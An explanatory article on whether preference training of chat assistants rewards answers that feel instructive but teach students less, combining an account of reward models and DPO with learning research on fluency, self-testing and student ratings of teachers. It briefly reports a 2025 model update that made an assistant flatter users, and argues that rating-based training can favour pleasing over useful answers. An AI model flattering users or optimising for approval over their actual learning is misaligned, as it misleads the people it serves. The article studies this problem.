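# Do people prefer AI answers that teach them less? Perceived learning, actual learning and preference training

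## What do ratings train a model to do, and what counts as learning?

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of existing text. To turn it into a chat assistant, developers train it further. In part of this process, called preference training, a person known as a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers then train the model to make answers of the chosen kind more likely.

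Students now do much of their studying with AI assistants. Answers to study questions can be compared by testing what students later know, as well as by asking raters which answer they prefer. Education researchers have long found that learners misjudge how much they have learned, and that easy instruction can feel more effective than it is. If raters make the same mistake, preference training could favour answers that people like more but learn less from. Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it does.

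Suppose a student doing homework asks an AI assistant why dividing by a fraction means turning it upside down and multiplying. The assistant could give a polished explanation: dividing by 2/3 means asking how many two-thirds fit into a number, and one whole holds one and a half of them, which is 3/2, so you multiply by 3/2. It could instead guide the student by asking how many quarter-pizzas are in one pizza, how many are in three, and what the student did to the three to get the second number. Both answers are correct, but the second leaves the student to find the reason.

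### From a rater's choice to a tuned model

Most later work builds on the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People first wrote good answers by hand, and the researchers trained a model to imitate them. That model then wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and about 40 contractors ranked the answers, four to nine at a time. Each ranking yielded between six pairwise comparisons (for four answers) and 36 (for nine).

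To learn from such pairs, developers need a rule that connects the quality of answers to the choices people make. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every answer a hidden score, r, and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a question doesn't change them, and a score of zero has no special meaning. If 73 of 100 raters choose the polished explanation over the guiding question, the explanation leads by one point. The score doesn't show why they chose it, because raters who found the explanation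 more accurate and raters who found it easier to read raise the score equally.

Nobody observes the scores directly, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to estimate them. It takes a question and an answer and outputs a number. Training adjusts it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair of answers is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. This penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point below. Once trained, the model can score answers that no person has read. Its accuracy is limited because people disagree. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of raters whose data they were trained on 72% of the time and those of new raters 70% of the time.

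In the last step the starting model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model to raise this quantity:

average reward − β × drift from the starting model

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become since the start of tuning, averaged over the answers the tuned model writes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for text like the text it trained on, and because without the penalty the tuned model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. The number β controls how strongly drift is penalized. Ouyang and colleagues set it at 0.02.

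This trade-off has an exact best solution:

tuned probability = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to that question add up to one. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the starting model gives the student the explanation and the guiding question equally often, and the explanation scores one point higher. With β at 1, the tuned model gives the explanation 73% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. That rises to 88% with β at 0.5 and to above 99.99% with β at 0.1. The tuned model can therefore give the explanation almost every time even though more than a quarter of raters preferred the question. However, the formula describes the optimum, and a training run of limited length only moves towards it. Because the formula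 multiplies starting probabilities, an answer that the starting model almost never writes stays rare unless its score is much higher than the others. If guiding questions are rare at the start, raters will also seldom see one to choose.

Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to skip the separate reward model, which they called direct preference optimization, or DPO. They turned the formula round. If probabilities follow from scores, then scores follow from probabilities:

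r(A) = β × log(tuned probability of A ÷ starting probability of A) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to the question, so it cancels out when Bradley–Terry subtracts one score from the other. Developers can then fit the model's own probabilities directly to the raters' choices. Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the steps are largest where the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the claimed equivalence between this method and the reward-model route (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) depends on an implicit assumption and can fail. Both methods train on a record of which answer raters preferred.

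DPO is still in use. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes training with it and lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier models that did the same. In practice, DPO is sometimes combined with a reward model. For writing tasks, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring sampled answers with an in-house reward model, building preference pairs from those scores, and then running DPO with β set to 0.1.

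### What a rating records

Ouyang and colleagues' contractors judged answers to questions they had not asked, and the paper concedes that they may have misread what the user wanted. For the final evaluations, their instructions defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the task. The listed examples of helpfulness included using clear language and not rambling, but none concerned what the user can do afterwards. In borderline cases, the instructions told contractors to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A contractor who compares the two fraction answers probably learned to divide fractions years ago, so they have no learning of their own to report and can only guess how much the student would learn.

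Users also supply ratings. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes chat applications that ask users to choose between two answers, and others that put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. Some raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, though developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. A win means only that the rater preferred that answer to the alternative shown, so the winning answer may still be poor or even incorrect. Lambert adds that the balance between judgements by humans and by other AI models is not public for the latest models.

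Human ratings are also only one of several training signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company's reward signals try to capture, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. An update that April added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further signal, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter people. A correctness check would not separate the two fraction answers, since both would pass, so which one scores higher can depend on which is judged nicer to receive.

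Raters can sense an explanation's fluency, meaning how easy it is to take in, as they read. Fluency is separate from correctness, length and confidence. An explanation that flips the wrong fraction can still read smoothly. The guiding question is correct and shorter than the explanation, but it is less fluent because the student has to stop and work something out. Lambert names length and formatting among the known biases in preference data, so an experiment on fluency has to hold both constant or it will measure their effects instead. The review *Relative Processing Fluency* reports that people's judgements depend less on how easy something is in absolute terms than on how easy it is compared with what came before or what they expected. A side-by-side comparison shows raters that contrast directly, and learners tend to take ease as a sign that they will remember.

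### Performance and learning

The student's week, with invented numbers, looks like this.

| When | What the student does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| While reading | Picks the explanation over the guiding question | A rating |
| A minute later | Predicts 80% on next week's test | Perceived learning |
| The same evening | Solves nine of ten exercises with the assistant open | Performance |
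| A week later, alone | Divides 3/4 by 2/5 | Retention |
| A week later, alone | Works out how many 2/3-litre jugs a 6-litre tank fills, having practised only bare sums | Transfer |

Preference training uses only the choice in the top row. Even the prediction a minute later measures something different from the rating, since a student may like an answer and still doubt they will remember it.

The distinction between learning and performance comes from memory research. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define learning as "relatively permanent changes in behavior or knowledge" that support retention and transfer. Performance is what an observer can measure during or right after practice, and it fluctuates. Pan and Bjork (2020) describe retention as keeping knowledge over weeks, months and years, and transfer as applying it in situations unlike the training. Only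 a later test, taken without help, can therefore show actual learning.

The distinction between performance and learning matters because performance often doesn't track learning closely. Soderstrom and Bjork review a 1930 experiment in which Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Rats that found no food at the end kept making many errors. When food appeared on day 11, their errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had always found food there. They had been learning the maze all along without showing it in their behaviour.

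Performance soon after studying can also favor the method that produces less lasting learning. In a study by Roediger and Karpicke, people read prose passages and then either reread them or took tests on them. The rereaders remembered more after five minutes, but the people who had taken tests remembered more after a week. Learners seem to ignore the delay when they predict their own recall. Koriat and colleagues had separate groups study word pairs and predict how much they would recall immediately, a day later or a week later. The three groups made about the same predictions, although actual recall fell steeply with the delay. So a student who has just read the fraction explanation and feels sure of next week's test may be judging accurately what they know that evening, but not what they will remember next week.

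### Reading effect sizes

Studies of teaching use tests that differ in length and difficulty, so researchers put results on a common scale. They subtract one group's average score from the other's and divide by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much learners' scores vary. If students who got the guiding question average 13.0 out of 20 on a test a week later, students who got the explanation average 12.2, and the SD is 4 points, the effect is 0.2 SD in favour of the guiding question.

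Researchers disagree about what counts as a large effect. The old rule of thumb, from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, calls 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, argues that this scale is misleading in education because Cohen drew on a handful of small laboratory experiments. Across 747 randomised trials of school programmes with standardised tests, the median effect was 0.10 SD. Kraft proposes calling effects under 0.05 SD small and those of 0.20 SD or more large. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, found that 36% of effects in such trials were below 0.05 SD. An intensive tutoring programme in Chicago raised mathematics scores by 0.23 SD, which moved the average student there from the 50th percentile to the 59th.

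These benchmarks don't apply directly to a short experiment with a chatbot. Effects are often two to four times as large on tests that researchers design around their own treatment as on broad state tests, and they tend to shrink when testing is delayed. Small studies also report larger effects, with a median of 0.24 SD in trials of up to 100 students and 0.03 SD in trials of more than 2,000. A gain of 0.3 SD on a same-day quiz may well be less impressive than a gain of 0.1 SD on a state exam.

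Research on AI in education has already run into this problem. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) discuss a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to measure ChatGPT's effect on student learning. It reported an effect of 0.7 on this scale, which would be extraordinary by Kraft's standards. Yan and colleagues think the figure probably reflects immediate success at the task. They cite an experiment in which students gave their peers better feedback with AI help but lost much of the advantage when the help stopped. Their short commentary doesn't group the 69 studies by type of test, so we don't know how much of the 0.7 would remain on a test a week later.

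### The question in exact form

Suppose raters compare two answers to the same question, A and B, and p is the share who choose A. A group of students is then split at random, with half reading A and half reading B. A week later, each student takes a test alone, and T(A) and T(B) are the two halves' average scores. Each student reads only one answer because if they read both, as raters do, we couldn't tell which one affected their score. When p is above one half, A has the higher reward and tuning shifts the model towards it. This does students no harm if T(A) is higher than T(B), and little harm if the two are nearly equal. We therefore need to know for which questions, raters, learners and tests p is above one half but T(A) is meaningfully lower than T(B).

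## Why does an easy explanation feel like learning?

A student who has just read the polished explanation of dividing by a fraction can't directly observe how well they have learned it. They can only estimate this from what psychologists call cues, such as how easy the explanation was to read or how quickly the rule comes to mind. Psychologists call the estimate a judgement of learning, and they usually measure it by asking people how likely they are, from 0 to 100%, to recall something later.

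Some of the cues people use to judge their learning are reliable. Material that feels difficult usually is difficult, and people score lower on it. Other cues have little to do with memory. *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments in which people expected to remember words better when the type was larger or easier to read, but remembered them no better. Ease seems like a good cue because things we know well do come to mind easily. It misleads us when it comes from something else, such as the typeface or having read the same sentence a minute ago.

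These judgements affect what people do next. *Metacognitive aspects of memory* (Koriat, 2007) gives the example of a student preparing for an exam. The student's result depends partly on judging what they have understood and dividing their time accordingly. A student who feels sure of fractions will stop studying them.

### Storage strength and retrieval strength

Bjork and Bjork (2024) explain the error with a distinction they first drew in 1992. A memory's retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now, and its storage strength is how firmly it connects with what else a person knows. The two can differ widely. A hotel guest recalls their room number without effort during the stay but loses it within a week, because the memory had high retrieval strength and low storage strength. The address of a childhood home may be hard to recall after forty years, but a person who hears it again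 relearns it at once.

Storage strength determines how slowly people will forget something, but they can observe only retrieval strength, because it determines what they can recall now. An explanation they read a minute ago has high retrieval strength whether or not they will remember it later.

The theory also predicts that the more easily something comes to mind, the less storage strength a person gains by studying it again. Rereading the fraction explanation after a minute would therefore add little, but working it out again on Thursday, after half forgetting it, would add more. Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for conditions that slow study down or cause errors at the time but improve later retention or transfer.

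### Rereading and self-testing

In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, the study of rereading and self-testing described earlier, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) tested one such difficulty. In their first experiment, 120 students read one passage of about 260 words twice. They read another once and then wrote down everything they could remember of it, without feedback. Recall after five minutes was slightly better with rereading (81% against 75%), but after a week it was clearly better with self-testing (56% against 42%). Students remembered about as much a week after self-testing as they did two days after rereading (54%).

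In a second experiment, 180 students each had four study periods, and the groups differed in how they split these between reading the passage and writing down what they remembered. The experiment also added a prediction before the final test, when each student rated from 1 to 7 how well they would remember the passage in a week.

| How the group spent four periods | Times they read the passage | Predicted memory in a week (1–7) | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
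|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four reading | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Three reading, one self-test | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| One reading, three self-tests | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students' predictions put the three groups in the same order as the five-minute results and in the opposite order to the one-week results they were meant to predict. When asked how well they would remember the passage in a week, the students seem to have reported how well they knew it at that moment. All three groups found the text about equally readable, so the readers' extra confidence probably came from rereading it so many times.

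After a week, the group that took three self-tests scored 1.26 SD higher than the group that only read. That is a very large effect compared with those of school programmes, but the test covered only the passage that students had studied. The groups' confidence ratings differed by less than one point on a seven-point scale. Each student used only one method, so none of them could compare the methods.

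### Mixed and blocked practice

In *Learning Concepts and Categories*, Kornell and Bjork (2008) had each of 120 students study paintings in two ways. The students saw 72 landscapes, six by each of 12 artists, for three seconds each with the artist's name below. For half the artists, all six paintings came in a row (blocked practice). For the other half, the paintings were mixed with those of other artists. The students then looked at new paintings by the same artists and picked the painter from a list. In the first round of this test, they got 61% right for the artists they had studied in the mixed order and 35% for the others, a difference of about 1 SD. Kornell and Bjork had expected blocked practice to work better, because seeing an artist's paintings together should make it easier to notice what they have in common.

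After the test, the researchers explained the two methods and asked which had helped more. Although 78% of the students had done better with mixed practice, 78% said that blocked practice had been at least as good. In a follow-up, 80 other students only had to say whether a new painting was by one of the artists they had studied. They recognised 77% of the new paintings by artists they had studied in mixed practice and 67% of those by artists from blocked practice. Yet 64 of the 80 said that blocked practice had taught them more. Kornell and Bjork attribute the mistake to fluency. A painting is easier to take in when it follows another in the same style, and they think the students mistook that ease for learning.

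The test began about 15 seconds after the last painting, so forgetting over days can't explain why the students misjudged what they could do. Deslauriers et al. (2019) found a similar mismatch between perceived and actual learning in Harvard physics classes.

### Judging with the answer in view

A student reading an explanation can see the answer, which they won't be able to do on a test. Koriat and Bjork (2005), in *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study*, argue that people fail to allow for this difference. They showed 20 students pairs of words for five seconds each and asked them to predict, for each pair, whether they would recall the second word when shown the first.

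Some of the pairs had a strong link in only one direction. In word-association surveys, 72% of people who hear "kittens" answer "cats", but only 2% of people who hear "cats" answer "kittens". The two words look closely related in either order when both are on the screen, but the order matters on the test. Students predicted they would recall 78% of the pairs in the easy direction, and they recalled 79%. For pairs in the hard direction, they predicted 76% and recalled only 60%.

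The students' predictions for the easy direction were almost perfect, and in another experiment, with 24 students and 60 pairs, the average prediction was 61% and average recall 58%. The students were overconfident where seeing the answer revealed a connection that the question alone would not have brought to mind. An explanation can work the same way. Once a student has read that two-thirds fits into one whole one and a half times, the step seems natural, but a week later the student has to come up with it from the sum alone.

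People make a related mistake when they judge how hard something is for someone else. Koriat and Bjork cite an experiment by Newton in which volunteers tapped out the rhythm of well-known songs and expected listeners to identify half of them. The listeners identified fewer than 3%. They also cite Kelley and Jacoby, who asked people to predict how hard others would find an anagram. People who had solved the anagram themselves predicted well, and those who saw the solution beside it did much worse. A contractor who compares two explanations for a student is in much the same position as the people who saw the solution, because the contractor also has the answers in view. This is an inference, since none of these experiments asked raters to compare explanations.

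### Fluent and halting lecturers

Raters in preference training compare two answers to the same question. Experiments in which one lecturer delivers the same script well or badly resemble this more closely than studies of rereading and blocked practice, which test ways of studying. In a 2013 study that Carpenter and colleagues summarise, students watched a one-minute video on a scientific concept. In one version the lecturer faced the camera and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other she hunched over a desk, read from notes and stumbled over her words. Students rated her 4.2 out of 5 on average in the smooth version and 1.5 in the halting one. Those who watched the smooth version predicted that they would recall about twice as much as they did, while those who watched the halting version made roughly accurate predictions. The two groups' recall scores did not differ significantly.

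The earlier lecture lasted only one minute and showed nothing but the lecturer. Carpenter and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a 22-minute animated lecture on signal detection theory, which analyses how people tell a real signal from noise. Students heard the lecturer but didn't see her. Witherby and Carpenter later used the same recordings with students who watched at home (*The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning*, 2022).

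| Experiment | Students | Predicted score, fluent / halting | Actual score, fluent / halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues, test at once | 70 | 62% / 62% | 66% / 65% |
| Same lecture, test after 10 minutes | 102 | 44% / 48% | 56% / 62% |
| Same lecture, test after a day | 91 | 63% / 57% | 60% / 52% |
| Witherby and Carpenter, online, test at once | 112 | 53% / 48% | 61% / 54% |
| Online again, test at once | 214 | 54% / 52% | 56% / 55% |

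Only one of these differences is statistically significant, which is that the fluent lecturer's students scored 0.43 SD higher after a day. Unlike in the one-minute study, they didn't predict reliably higher scores. When Carpenter and colleagues asked students what they had based their predictions on, most named the difficulty of the material or their own ability to learn. Of the 44 students who heard the fluent version and took the test a day later, only 12 said they had relied heavily on the lecturer, and those 12 did overestimate their scores. In every group, students who predicted higher scores tended to get them, so they had some insight into their own learning.

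Fluency had a larger effect on answers to vaguer questions. In the first online experiment, students who heard the fluent lecturer rated how well they had learned the material at 2.67 out of 5, compared with 2.20 for the halting lecturer, a difference of 0.52 SD. They were also much more willing to recommend her (3.44 compared with 2.47). Results were similar in the second online experiment. Picking the better of two answers is more like recommending a lecturer than predicting a test score, so preference data may reflect fluency even where learners' predictions don't.

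Other replications have used different lecturers and topics. *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2020) reports two experiments in which fluency raised students' judgements of how much they had learned but did not change their test scores. Telling students beforehand that the lecturer was experienced or inexperienced made no difference. But in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020) found that fluency can improve learning as well as confidence.

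These results don't show that students learn less from fluent teaching. If raters chose between the two recordings, nearly all would presumably choose the fluent one, and students would learn about as much from it or slightly more. A developer could infer little about learning from that choice, but acting on it would do no harm. It might even help, because students in the 2020 experiments were more interested in the material after a fluent lecture and more willing to attend the class, and a single test doesn't measure any resulting gains.

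### Thinking one knows how a zipper works

People also overestimate how much they understood before a lesson began. Rozenblit and Keil showed this in 2002, using a procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a full, step-by-step causal explanation of four of them and rated their understanding again, this time lower. Next, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated themselves once more.

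Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

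One account, in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. Someone who opens a zipper every day may think they understand its mechanism. Similarly, a student who can reliably divide fractions by turning the second one upside down and multiplying may believe they know why the method works. People rate their understanding lower after they try to explain how something works. Finding a gap in their knowledge of that thing can't be the whole reason, because Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also lowers the ratings. Trying to explain anything may remind people how much an explanation requires.

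People can rate an answer without explaining anything. To answer the guiding question about quarter-pizzas, a student has to give part of an explanation, so the question may lower the student's confidence even if it teaches them more.

### Which difficulties help

Not all difficulty improves learning, so an assistant would not necessarily teach better if its answers were harder to read. In 2011 Diemand-Yauman and colleagues reported that students learned more from material in a hard-to-read font. But across dozens of later experiments, hard-to-read print has on average made people slower and less confident without improving what they recall or apply to new situations. In Witherby and Carpenter's second experiment, about half the students saw slides faded enough to make the text noticeably less clear but still legible. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of students who saw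 clear slides.

Making out letters in a bad font and waiting for a halting lecturer's next word both take effort, but that effort doesn't involve the ideas being taught. Students who test themselves, by contrast, practise recalling the content, as they will have to do on the later test. Students who see paintings in a mixed order can compare artists directly, and Kornell and Bjork suggest that this comparison may be what helps.

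Even a useful kind of difficulty doesn't help learners who can't overcome it. Kornell and Bjork showed this with a word puzzle, in which 20 students looked for the one word that completes six phrases, such as "fire" for "___ cracker" and "___ truck". Students later remembered 34% of the solutions when the six clues came in a row, but 22% when clues to different puzzles were mixed together and they could hardly solve any of them. Likewise, the question about quarter-pizzas should help only a student who can answer it, and a beginner may need the explanation first.

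Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* argues that the effects on people's judgements in experiments with fonts are contrived and unlikely to harm how people study in real life, and that researchers should examine more realistic differences, such as those between lecturers. AI explanations differ in wording, structure and how much they leave for the student to do, but seldom in typeface, so the experiments on self-testing and mixed practice are a better guide to them than the experiments on fonts.

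### Can learners correct the error?

Learners judge their own learning much more accurately after a delay, provided they can't see the answer when they judge. Koriat and Bjork describe experiments by Nelson and Dunlosky in which people studied word pairs and predicted their recall either immediately or after a delay. Delayed predictions were far more accurate than immediate ones when people saw only the first word of each pair, but not when they saw both. People who see only the first word can try to recall the second, as they will have to on the test, and notice whether they succeed. Raters in preference training normally have neither advantage, because they choose right away with both answers on the screen.

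Taking a test can also help. Koriat and Bjork (2006), in *Illusions of competence during study can be remedied by manipulations*, found that learners' predictions became less inflated after they had studied and taken a test, and that the test mattered more than the studying. But Kornell and Bjork's students had answered 48 test questions, with the correct artist shown after each mistake, and most still favoured blocked practice. The researchers asked 28 of them which artists had appeared in blocks. For those artists the students were right 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. They couldn't learn from their results which method worked, because they didn't remember which method went with which artist.

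Warnings work under some conditions. In a companion paper, Koriat and Bjork (2006) compared two remedies for overconfidence about remembering word pairs. One let learners experience how hard the misleading pairs were to recall, and the other led them to reason about why such pairs mislead. Both improved predictions for pairs the learners had already studied, but only the reasoning improved predictions for new pairs.

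People often have the knowledge they need but don't apply it. When Koriat, Bjork and colleagues (2004) asked separate groups to predict their recall after different delays, the groups ignored the delay. Those predicting a week ahead expected to recall more than 50% and recalled less than 20%. When the researchers instead asked the same person about several delays, the predictions fell with time much as real recall does. People know that they forget, but a question about a single date doesn't prompt them to take forgetting into account.

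Most of this evidence on remedies comes from lists of word pairs, and the results might differ for explanations several paragraphs long. *Do immediate judgments of learning alter memory performance?* (2025), a meta-analysis, concludes that predicting how well they will remember something can change what people remember, although it found signs that journals favour studies reporting an improvement. Researchers who ask only one group of students for predictions may therefore mistake an effect of the asking for an effect of the lesson.

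## Do students learn most from the teachers they rate highest?

*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) traces student ratings of university teachers to the 1920s and reports that nearly all North American colleges now collect them, usually in the last weeks of a course. Administrators use the averages to help decide whom to hire, promote and pay more. According to University Affairs' *Do universities put too much weight on student evaluations of teaching*, ratings spread partly because governments made transparency a condition of funding.

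Student ratings of teachers are the closest large-scale precedent for preference training. In both cases, people judge teaching and an institution then favours what they rated higher. Universities also keep exam results, so researchers can check whether students learned more from the teachers they rated highly.

### The same physics class, taught two ways

The Harvard physics experiment mentioned earlier compares students' sense of learning with their test scores while holding the material constant. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, ran it with 149 students in two introductory mechanics courses. In week 12 they randomly assigned each student to one of two rooms, each with an instructor the students had not met. For a class on static equilibrium, one room had a lecture and the other had active teaching. For the next class,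 on fluids, the rooms swapped methods, so every student had both methods and each instructor taught both.

The two versions used the same slides, handouts and sample problems. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems as fluently as possible while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups, and the instructor then gave the same full solution. Instructors still spent about half of the active class explaining. The planned difference was whether students attempted a problem before seeing how to solve it. An assistant that asks the guiding question about quarter-pizzas and then gives the explanation would be teaching much like the active class.

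At the end of each class, students rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. One of the researchers had written the test from a list of learning objectives without seeing the slides, and the instructors never saw it. Students scored 0.46 SD higher after active classes than after lectures, but rated their learning 0.56 SD lower. They also said they would rather have all their physics classes taught as lectures.

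Students preferred the version of the class that taught them less, which is the pattern that would cause trouble in preference training. However, they took the test within minutes of the class, so it doesn't measure retention. The experiments on self-testing suggest the active group's lead would have grown over the following week, but the study had no later test to confirm this.

Of the 17 students Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed, 15 found the active class disjointed, 14 described frustration and confusion, and 10 worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Nobody complained about working in groups. In the survey data, students who thought the instructor taught effectively reported learning about half an SD more. Once the researchers controlled for this, the teaching method made no significant difference to how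 much students felt they had learned. Further interviews showed that students took "effective" to mean clear, organised and smooth, which fits the account of fluency given earlier. Among students who knew more physics beforehand, the sense of learning tracked test scores more closely.

Students' attitudes to active learning can improve over a semester. In another physics course taught actively, the instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining the evidence for the method and warning that fluency can mislead. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their view of active learning had improved significantly, and 75% said the talk had helped. Deslauriers and colleagues report no comparison group without the talk, so the improvement may have come partly from experience of the method. Deslauriers also told the Harvard Gazette that overall course ratings went up in every Harvard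 course the team had converted to active learning. Students may therefore favour the lecture if asked after one class, but not if asked after a semester.

Results from outside Harvard are mixed. In the survey reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* (2021), 77% of students in courses with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in courses with a lot of it, so some of the gap can last for a whole course. But in a randomised crossover trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (2024), medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions, the opposite of the Harvard result. The paper suggests that students with a degree and a year of medical school may judge their learning better, although the result did not depend on how well they had done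 academically.

Two other studies found little difference in ratings, so students don't always mark down teaching that demands more of them. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) found that an activity-based workshop was associated with more knowledge and confidence but not with better evaluations. In *Transforming a Large-Enrollment Neuroscience Course With Active Learning* (2026), average ratings barely changed when a course moved from lectures to active teaching.

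### Following students into later courses

The Harvard experiment covered two class meetings. Researchers have to follow students for longer to learn whether those taught by highly rated teachers keep what they learned, and these longer studies face two problems. Good students may choose good teachers, which makes those teachers look more effective than they are. A teacher can also raise marks on the course exam by drilling students on likely questions.

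The US Air Force Academy avoids both problems. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. The registrar randomly assigned students to introductory calculus sections of about 20. All sections had the same syllabus and took the same exams at the same time. One professor marked each exam question for every student, so a lenient professor couldn't raise only their own students' grades. All students, including humanities majors, then had to take courses that build on calculus, such as physics, statistics and aeronautics.

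Carrell and West could therefore calculate two scores for each calculus professor. One was how much better the professor's students did in calculus than their backgrounds would predict, and the other was how much better they did in the later courses. Economists call such scores value added. The two are related like this:

effect on later courses = ρ × effect on calculus grades + a separate contribution

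ρ is the share of a professor's effect on calculus grades that carries over to later courses, so it would be 1 if students kept everything. The estimate was −0.14, not significantly different from zero, so the extra marks that some professors produced in calculus did not last. Professors did affect later courses through the separate contribution, which could be a deeper understanding that the calculus exam didn't test. A professor one SD better on either score raised students' results on that score by about 0.05 SD, a small effect.

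Students gave higher ratings to professors whose classes did well in calculus, with a correlation of 0.36 between the two rankings, but the correlation between ratings and results in later courses was −0.31. The same reversal appeared on all six rating questions that Carrell and West report, including one that asked students how much they had learned. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the ratings.

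Students of professors with more than three years' experience did worse in calculus but better afterwards. Carrell and West can only speculate about the reason. All the professors saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have taught more narrowly to it. Students who did badly under a weak professor may also have worked harder later to repair their grades, which would make that professor's teaching look better than it was. The reversal may be specific to calculus. In an earlier version of the study, Carrell and West describe ratings across all subjects only as "poor predictors" of later results.

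In a second study, *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011) followed 1,206 students who entered Bocconi University in Milan, which teaches economics, management and law, in 1998. The university randomly assigned students to classes separately for each compulsory course, and all of a course's classes within a degree programme followed the same syllabus and took the same exam. The researchers measured a teacher's effectiveness by the grades students later got in other compulsory courses, adjusting for factors such as entry test scores and class size. They calculated a separate measure from grades in the teacher's own course.

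When a teacher was one SD more effective, students' later grades were 0.086 SD higher, but their ratings of the overall quality of the teaching were about half an SD lower, which would move a teacher from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile. When Braga and colleagues instead measured effectiveness by grades in the teacher's own course, a one-SD increase went with ratings 0.24 SD higher. Students filled in the forms before the exam, so they can't have been rewarding teachers for a generous grade they had already received, though they may have expected one. The researchers also adjusted for students' earlier grades to check whether students of bad teachers were simply catching up afterwards, and the effectiveness scores stayed much the same.

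### A model of why students mark good teachers down

Braga and colleagues explain the result with a model in which teachers divide their time between real teaching and drilling for the exam:

grade = μ × h(effort) + (1 − μ) × d

Here μ is the share of real teaching, between 0 and 1, h(effort) is the grade that a student's own work would earn, and d is the grade that drilling gives everybody. Students care about their grade minus the burden of their effort, which is lighter for able students. They rate the teacher by how well off the course leaves them.

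If students choose the amount of effort that suits them best, a little more real teaching makes them better off only when h(effort) is greater than d. For example, if drilling would give everyone 26 out of 30 on a Bocconi exam, a student whose own work would earn 24 prefers the drilling and marks the real teacher down, while a student whose work would earn 28 does the opposite. Neither student has misjudged anything. In this model, ratings are a poor guide to learning because students want grades with little effort, whereas in the Harvard experiment students misread how much they had learned. Telling students about fluency could correct that misreading, but not their preference for grades with little effort.

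The model predicts that able students will give more accurate ratings, and the data fit this prediction. In classes where more than about 27% of students had top-quarter entry scores, the negative link between effectiveness and ratings was only a quarter as strong as in the full sample. Braga and colleagues also found that students gave lower ratings on cold or rainy days, although the forms asked about the whole course and students completed them before that day's lecture. This fits the assumption that students report how satisfied they feel, but it doesn't show that they care only about grades and effort.

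### Why small studies gave a different answer

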